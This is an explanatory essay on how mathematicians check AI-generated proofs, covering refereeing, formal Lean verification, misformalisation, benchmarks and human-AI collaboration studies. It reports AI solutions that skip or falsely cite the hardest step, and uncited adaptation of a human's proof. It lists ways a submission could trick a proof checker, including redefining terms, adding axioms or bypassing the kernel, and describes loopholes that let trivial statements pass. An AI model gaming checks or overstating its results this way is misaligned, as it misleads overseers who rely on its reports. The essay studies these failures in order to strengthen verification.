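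The contributors knew where the difficulty lay and had written this down before the test. This matters because the referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but the hardest step only briefly, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. On an open problem, nobody has written down which step is hardest, so the referee has to find it in a solution that gives most of its detail to other steps.

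Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a related theorem. Several of the solutions used his terminology, and even the same letters as labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission. But they had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations, so the missing citations didn't affect the verdict.

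### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* counted 377 claimed proofs, while Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported 372 problems. First Proof needed 30 referees and a two-day meeting to check 39 solutions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would occupy about 555 referees for two days, even if none exceeded First Proof's 12-page limit.

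Neither count includes problems the model tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, an outsider can't estimate how often the model is right, so can't tell how suspicious to be of a manuscript nobody has read yet.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch, one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used its construction. Three papers out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the mistakes found by then. Checking a random sample would give better evidence about the rest. If referees had picked 39 of the manuscripts at random and found all of them sound, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the collection, or about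 50 papers, was wrong. This assumes that the referees never miss an error.

Many errors are also repairable, as they were in the 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed.

Mathematicians disagreed about the release. One topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that they now had to check "all this garbage" or concede that OpenAI had proved the conjectures, and compared this to the political tactic of "flooding the zone". Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, thought the release clearly included major advances. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data.

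Some of the papers were too vague to refute. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field because they weren't detailed enough to count as proofs. A referee can reject a proof by finding one step that fails, but only if the author has written out the steps. Other papers seemed correct but were hard to read, which has also been a problem with Anthropic's results. In August 2026 one of its researchers announced an answer to an old question about the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that it would cause difficulties for readers.

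### Counterexamples that anyone can check

Some answers need little checking. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it.

The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another. For example, one rule turns the point (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). A second rule, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes the first. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much a rule stretches space near each point, and for the first rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a rule's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes it.

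Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map in three dimensions. Like a graceful labelling of a tree, it is a certificate that can be checked directly. To check it, we multiply out the Jacobian determinant and see that all the variables cancel, then put in two different points and see that they give the same result. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two places. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) notes that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

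Not every disproof can be checked this way. The first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers with this property, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

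Checking any one such set requires only addition. But one set rules out only fractions above a certain size, and refuting the conjecture requires a suitable set for every fraction, however small, so someone has to check a general argument. Astra's current argument doesn't show how large the sets have to be.

Problems whose solutions a program can test also have difficulties. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection of these in July 2026 because the programs might have failed to recognise correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the collection has no solution of the required kind, so a system could work on one of those problems indefinitely without an overseer learning anything.

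### Letting a computer check the steps

A computer can check almost any argument that is written as a formal proof. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, we write the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m* and give *k* + *m* as the number whose double is their sum. We then justify 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) by citing a rule from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks each step against Lean's rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

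First Proof's referees kept finding proofs that called the hardest step "standard" instead of proving it. Formal proof checking deals with this weakness because the proof checker's kernel rejects any proof that skips a step. The overseer also doesn't have to know the answer or follow the argument.

Adamczewski and Bloom list several ways a dishonest submission might still get past a careless overseer. The code could prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, assume the conclusion as an extra axiom, or bypass the kernel. They therefore use a program called Comparator, which compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in an isolated environment. The overseer has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment, but not the AI.

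At first, about 42% of the papers in OpenAI's release came with formal proofs, and the share was rising. But Quanta Magazine reported technical problems in a handful of the formal statements. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Mathlib, said that some appeared weaker than the papers' claims or seemed to cover only part of the result, though he had not confirmed this himself. He added that no automatic procedure can establish that a formal statement means the same as the original, so human experts have to read it.

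### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement that doesn't say what the original mathematical statement says is a misformalisation. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which Braun set as homework, shows how easily one can happen. In symbols, it says that every *n* from 2 upwards has positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with

4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number *n* ≥ 2, the equation 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so if the author of the formal statement forgets this, 1/2 becomes 0, and so does 4/*n* for every *n* above 4. Choosing *x* = *y* = *z* = 2 then solves the equation for all those *n*, since it becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy, so the whole "conjecture" can be proved in a few lines. If the author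 uses exact division but forgets to require that *n* is at least 2, an AI could "disprove" the conjecture just as easily by taking *n* = 1, because three such fractions can't add up to 4.

Division by zero causes a similar problem. Lean gives every division a value, and the value of *x*/0 is 0. In ordinary mathematics 1/*x* is never 0, but in Lean it is 0 when *x* is 0. If a conjecture claims that a fraction is never 0, an AI might refute the formal version with a number that makes the denominator 0. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a related error that occurred while an AI model was working on a method for multiplying large numbers. Lean interpreted the exponent in 12^(1/7) as a division of natural numbers, rounded it down to 0, and treated the whole expression as 1. The kernel could not detect the mistake, because 12⁰ is 1.

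Even careful experts make mistakes like these. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal versions of the main results of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal, and reviewed every statement in depth. They then asked AI models to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The task may be harder than this suggests, because the team started with the easiest statements.

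In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption it needed. One theorem, for example, gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm and the limit are both 0, but the quantity being limited is positive. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial, and an expert reader would probably have supplied the missing assumption without noticing.

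The team fixed the mistakes, and by October other groups had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. The proofs offer some reassurance because they show that those 40 statements are not accidentally false, though some could still be accidentally too weak.

Browning and colleagues also report that a public repository of 3,604 formal statements, most of them about open problems, has had 511 corrections for misformalisation, or about one for every seven statements. This isn't quite an error rate, because one statement can need several corrections and some mistakes probably remain.

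Misformalisations are harder to notice in open problems than in published theorems. If the formal version of a theorem from the *Annals* turns out to have a three-line proof, the formalisation is obviously wrong. But an open problem might have a short solution that everyone missed, so the overseer has to reread the formal statement. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to treat an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof as a sign of misformalisation, which is useful for open problems too.

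Sometimes nobody is certain how a problem should be stated. One Erdős problem is about sets of "positive density", where density is the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share never settles as we count further but keeps moving between a lower and an upper value. An AI agent that searched for formal proofs disproved the claim for sets whose share settles and proved it for the upper value. The version for the lower value is still open. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved, which relies on a judgement about what Erdős meant.

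### Labels that overstate what somebody proved

A project can also collect valid formal proofs without establishing its main claim. Mickus and Petkevičius audited an online campaign in which people and AI systems try to multiply whole numbers in fewer steps than mathematicians had thought necessary. The website marked five of the campaign's ten targets as "Proved". Three of those five had proofs of the full claim, while the other two had proofs only of special cases with fixed numbers.

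Mickus also spent two days working on one of the unsolved targets with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none helped to close the target, so a progress report listing 21 verified theorems would have been true but very misleading. Two of the theorems concerned the wrong object because the model had misread what the number 1,152 counted in the project's data.

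An AI could check for problems like these, but the available models can accept bad formal statements or reject good ones. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test of AI systems that compare papers with their formal versions. Of the claims that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as having a faithful formal version, 17.9% had a weaker one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it identified only 52.4% of the claims that did have faithful versions. An overseer who used GPT-6 Sol would avoid false acceptances but would have to reread many good statements by hand. That seems reasonable, since a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

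### Testing AI with formal proofs

Formal proofs let researchers test AI systems on open problems without asking experts to read the answers. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on sequences such as the primes. A model could resolve a conjecture by submitting a formal proof that it was true or that it was false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures with a budget of $50 each, and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 with a budget of $200 each.

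Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, but the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* had received a lot. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. The final set contains 68 formal conjectures, including the Erdős–Straus conjecture. Using famous problems also makes it less likely that an overlooked paper already contains the answer, as one did in October 2025. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal proof can't rule this out, because the kernel doesn't check whether a result is new.

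Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra resolved three more, including the problem from 1931. All these attempts cost over $220,000.

An overseer can be very sure of those five results but knows much less about the failures. A model might have found a correct argument but been unable to translate it into Lean, perhaps because the argument relied on known theorems that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The kernel also rejects good proofs with small gaps, which First Proof's referees could pass. Formal checking therefore produces very few false acceptances when the statement is right, but an unknown number of false rejections.

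Each result still depends on the formal statement being right, and wrong statements are more likely to appear among solved problems than unsolved ones. Adamczewski thinks that at least some of the sequence conjectures are probably misformalised, and that these are easier to resolve. Suppose 25 of the 492 conjectures are misformalised, and a model resolves 80% of those and 27% of the others. It would then resolve 20 wrong statements and 126 right ones, so about one in seven of its results would be worthless. This share is larger when the problems are harder. If one of the 68 Erdős statements had contained an easy loophole, Astra might have scored three instead of two, and a third of its apparent successes would have been false.

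The remedy takes fairly little work, because someone only has to reread the statements that an AI has resolved. The team that first attempted the sequence conjectures had people review all 44 that its system resolved, and found no misformalisations. Bloom studied all five of Astra's solutions and wrote an explanation of each, and so would probably have noticed a loophole.

Adamczewski also compared two programs that check submissions. The first accepted 147 of Opus 4.8's solutions. The second, Comparator, rejected five of these, all for conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that the first program had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory, for a total of 144. Such disagreements are rare, but an overseer can use them to choose which results to examine.

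### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to referee. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Because correct proofs are so rare, a reader's general impression that this one looked sound would not have been nearly enough to accept it.

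The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier for any Lean proof.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement is right. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In Mathlib's version, if the function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathematicians don't normally need to exclude 1, because the zeta function has no value there. But Lean has to give it some value, as it does for division by zero, so the formal statement excludes 1.

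Mathlib contained this statement well before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted its wording to suit the argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory have examined the wording carefully.

The second question is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third is whether it proves the right theorem. To check this, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

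Finally, the proof might exploit a flaw in the kernel, so several programs written by different people in different programming languages also checked it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes some of these checks. One program, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on a powerful computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three. It is very unlikely that all these programs have a flaw that lets through the same false step. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

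Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, had returned no verdict because they didn't support one of the constructions in the proof. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection. An overseer who treated every result other than acceptance as a failure would have raised a false alarm.

Sutherland's figures also indicate how much of the checking people could leave to the computer. The full proof contains 1,468,418 definitions and theorems. The file that states Alpöge's five main theorems, along with everything in Mathlib they rely on, contains 51,692. An error outside that file could make the proof fail but couldn't change the meaning of the theorems.

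On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written a proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. AI can evidently help people reject a long prose proof quickly, but to accept one, they would have to be confident that no problems remained anywhere in it.

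### Understanding a proof after checking it

The checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but did not explain why. According to Torres, written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to finish.

Anthropic checked an earlier result about the zeta function in two ways. Two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied Claude's argument to understand it and compare it with previous work, while Claude and another employee produced a formal proof. The formal proof made an error very unlikely, and the mathematicians could judge what was new.

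Reading a proof can also reveal more than the computer has certified. One of the Erdős problems that Astra resolved concerns colouring the nodes of a network so that no two joined nodes have the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered networks in which any *n* nodes would need only two colours if we removed at most *f*(*n*) edges. They suspected that, however slowly *f*(*n*) grows, some of these networks need infinitely many colours. Astra's formal proof shows that three colours are always enough for some growing function *f*, but doesn't specify which function. Adamczewski and Bloom worked out from the argument that three colours seem to be enough when *f*(*n*) is about log *n* / log log *n*.

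## Studies of people and AI solving problems together

Most of the people who checked those proofs saw only the finished work. Someone who works on a problem alongside an AI system also sees which attempts failed and which steps were difficult, which may help them judge the answer better. But they may become attached to the answer, or stop checking the system's work if it is usually right.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (effect size −0.23).

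People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so participants would have been right more often if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

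A person can lower the score by overruling the AI, even if they are fairly good at spotting its mistakes. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI judges 73 correctly. Suppose the person overrules 12 of the 27 wrong verdicts and 16 of the 73 right ones. They overrule wrong verdicts at twice the rate of right ones, but the score still falls from 73 to 69. With two possible answers, overruling this AI raises the score only if the person overrules wrong verdicts at more than 2.7 times the rate of right ones. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than 19 times as high.

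People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between given options (−0.27), and slightly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation.

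Because finding a proof is closer to creation and accepting one is a decision, a mathematician might help an AI find a proof but make the final verdict less reliable. This is a guess based on experiments that used much simpler tasks and all date from before mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people on many more tasks, which makes losses from combining the two more likely. On an open problem, it is also hard to know in advance whether the person or the AI is the better judge.

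### Deciding in advance who judges what

One way to avoid bad overrulings is to decide beforehand when to rely on the AI's judgment and when to rely on a person's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this by having people and an AI check whether AI-written statements were true. Using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating otherwise gave better results than using either alone.

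To see why this can work, suppose an AI judges 100 statements. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 76 of those right, but it gets only 12 of the other 20 right. People are right 80% of the time on both groups. The AI alone gets 88 right, and people alone get 80. If people judge only the 20 uncertain statements and the AI judges the rest, people get 16 right and the AI gets 76, for a total of 92.

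Jain and colleagues also gave the human raters an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy further. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but they were better at deciding when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

If nobody knows the answer to a problem, an overseer would have to test how reliable the AI's confidence is on other questions with known answers, and couldn't be sure it was as reliable on this one. A search also can't find evidence that settles the problem. But the AI can still show the overseer a calculation or a possible counterexample without giving its own verdict.

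### Who solved the Erdős problems

Volunteers kept a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 30, 2026. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang and colleagues counted the problems in each of the register's categories.

| Category | Problems | Human involvement | Comparable literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | not significant | none found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | not significant | found afterwards |
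| AI building on literature | 37 | not significant | known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | significant | varies |

The register lists about as many problems for collaboration as for work without significant human involvement, which it splits into three categories that together cover up to 118 problems. Collaboration seems to have twice as many problems when it is compared only with the standalone AI category.

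Neither comparison shows which way of working is better. The register doesn't record how many problems people and AI attempted together, or how many AI attempted alone. If people tried 200 problems with AI and the AI tried 2,000 alone, similar totals would mean very different success rates. People also choose which problems to work on, and contributors decide what to report. The lists mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and a problem can change category when somebody finds an older paper. The 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom chose in advance give a success rate for AI alone, but nobody has run the same test with people and AI working together.

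A person can also have "significant" involvement without being able to judge the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, who left university before finishing, asks one chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh copy to check, and repeats this until the result looks workable. Price and a friend, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

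Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, instead tries to understand each idea the AI produces, then simplifies and generalises it. He credits AI with most of the ideas in many of his recent papers, but says his final proofs are simpler and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Although he and Price both use AI heavily, only van Doorn would be likely to notice a false step.

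Price and Barreto were closely involved, but they made a different mistake by overlooking an earlier solution. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that an AI had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

Published papers give a similarly one-sided picture. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used an AI model to search 32,944 mathematics preprints for statements about AI use. In 1,712 of the preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantive contribution. These papers discussed 717 named open problems and reported fully resolving 510 (71%). That rate is self-reported and covers only papers that their authors chose to post.

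### A proof with one gap

Individual collaborations can show more about what the person contributed. *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (Lackenby, 2026) answers a question about groups, which are collections of operations such as the symmetries of an object.

The symmetries of a square are all combinations of a quarter turn, σ, and a flip, τ. Three rules describe them completely: σ⁴ = 1, τ² = 1 and τ⁻¹στ = σ⁻¹. The first means that four quarter turns bring the square back to where it started. If we drop any one of the rules, the other two allow infinitely many different combinations. A list of rules with this property is called just finite.

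Writing σ³ instead of σ⁻¹ in the last rule gives the same symmetries, because three quarter turns in one direction equal one in the other. But the list is no longer just finite, because dropping the first rule now leaves only 16 combinations. The open question was whether every finite group has at least one just finite list.

Lackenby gave the question to Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. It proposed essentially the proof in the published paper, then found a flaw that it couldn't fix. The argument failed if dropping a rule left a group in which every element was a power of a single element. Lackenby found a fix, which the AI confirmed and wrote up. In the final proof, this case can arise only if the original group also consists of powers of one element, and Lackenby deals with those groups separately.

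First Proof's referees had to search for the hardest step in each AI solution, but Lackenby learned where it was from the AI. The system is designed to give this kind of help by highlighting passages where its own reviews have stalled and keeping a record of failed approaches (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026, *AI co-mathematician*). This directs the mathematician's attention to the right place if the AI flags the right steps. If it flags the wrong ones, an error in an unflagged passage may be even easier to miss.

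The paper's referee, who hadn't worked with the AI, also improved the result by noticing that the argument covered another large class of groups. A careful reader can learn a lot from a proof alone, though seeing how somebody found it can help.

### Carlo Pagano and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Lackenby had to understand the proof before anyone could finish it. In a later collaboration, the mathematician Carlo Pagano understood the main idea only after AI agents had completed the proof.

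The problem is about factorisation. An ordinary whole number breaks into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we also allow the square root of −5, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians use a finite group called the class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails.

In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. One prediction concerns systems made by adding the square root of a negative number. In each class group, we count the elements *x* for which *x* + *x* + *x* + *x* + *x* = 0, writing the group's operation as addition. The count is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, and the predicted average is 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three copies of *x* in 1971, but for five they couldn't even show the average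 was finite.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof found by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how the work progressed. The agents first found a much better upper limit than the previous best, then showed that the average stays below some fixed number. The researchers pushed them to find the exact value. The agents then proved that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it is 2.

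A simple substitution is central to the proof. Instead of working directly with five copies of *x*, the agents introduced a second element *y* and required that

2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*.

Together these give 4*x* = −*x*, so 5*x* = 0. Each of the two conditions involves only three terms, like the case mathematicians had already solved. The agents still faced a difficult counting problem, and they used methods from a distant area of mathematics on it.

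Pagano worked out this idea from the finished proof and turned it into a method for any odd prime. For seven copies of *x*, for example, setting 2*x* = *y*, 2*y* = *z* and 2*z* = *x* gives 8*x* = *x*, so 7*x* = 0. Pagano gave the method back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the results in a second, 70-page paper. Another DeepMind system, Aletheia2, used the method to improve the known limit for seven.

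AI did most of the checking. Several Cogentic agents wrote proofs independently. One set of reviewers looked for errors in each draft, while another compared drafts to find shared mistakes. The reviewers assumed every step was wrong until it was proved. If a draft failed, the system kept any smaller results that were sound. Cogentic then wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, and they passed its automated check.

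Pagano was unusually well qualified to supervise this work, having written his doctorate under Lenstra, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the agents made both the initial discovery and the later advances under his guidance. His guiding them is consistent with his understanding the idea late, because someone can choose a worthwhile goal without knowing how to reach it.

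Because the theorem had a formal proof, Pagano needed to understand only its statement to accept it. Without that proof, he would have had to understand every step or trust the AI reviewers. He did need to understand the substitution to see what else the method could prove, and some of that understanding came through Aletheia2, which helped to digest Cogentic's long output.

### What students can do without the AI

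Students often don't know their subject well, and several experiments have tested whether they question what an AI tells them. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp and colleagues, 2023), 39 physics students solved problems with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users wrongly believed that nearly half of their solutions were correct. They copied and pasted 42% of their queries, compared with 4% among the search engine users.

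Those problems had known answers, but an essay has no single right answer. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people, mostly students, to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Somebody who can't remember what an essay says is unlikely to have checked it carefully. But the groups were small, and people can forget an essay's wording and still understand its argument.

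Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,100 people on creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. AI sometimes helped people while they used it, but those who had used it could do worse on a final task without it.

In a study of nearly 1,000 school pupils in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without chatbots. A second chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. However, the researchers had given it correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which nobody could do for an open problem.

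How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations did better than those who just had the AI write the code. This is only a correlation, and more curious developers may both ask more questions and learn more.

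Someone already knew the answer to every question used in these experiments. Still, the results suggest that people who work on a problem with an AI but leave the difficult parts to it can become less able to judge the work.

### Auditing what people understand

AI companies face this problem in their own research. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who realises on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it.

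Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it. They then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. Participants may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. The meeting is called at short notice so participants can't learn the work just for the audit. Someone must be able to explain each important part. If nobody can, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until somebody does. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases.

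The auditors don't need to examine everything. If people fail to understand a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When *f* is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. The audits would probably miss a failure that occurred only once, as would the random checks of a conference schedule.

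Bodkin and colleagues examined code submissions to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations to find out whether human attention is declining. People still reviewed about 80% of submissions that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on this code as in early 2024, and 36% as many on code that showed signs of AI use.

Reviewers may have been spreading about the same effort over much more code, as we would expect if volume were the main problem. Regular contributors who used AI typically submitted about three times as much code as before. If each line attracts about a third as many comments, the total number of comments stays roughly the same. But comments are a rough measure, and comments per line might also fall because the code has become cleaner or because AI reviewers have already pointed out the obvious mistakes.

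The audits' seventeen 90-minute meetings would take about 25 hours, and preparing for them would take much longer. Auditors need expert knowledge, months of access to a company's code and plans, and enough time to understand each piece of work themselves. Few people outside the companies have this expertise, and those who do may depend on the companies for income or access. A failed audit could also delay a release while competitors continue. Nobody has tried the audits at a leading AI company, so it isn't clear how consistently auditors would grade or how often teams would fail.

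Passing an audit also wouldn't show that a result was right, because a team could understand every detail of an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Pagano might have failed an audit on the day the agents finished their proof, even though the theorem was correct.

The proposed standard is strictest for design, code and process, where auditors can compare researchers' answers with the work. For findings and their interpretation, researchers need only show that they are familiar with the results and have considered them properly. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. This is fair to them, but it makes the audit least demanding on the questions that nobody can yet answer.
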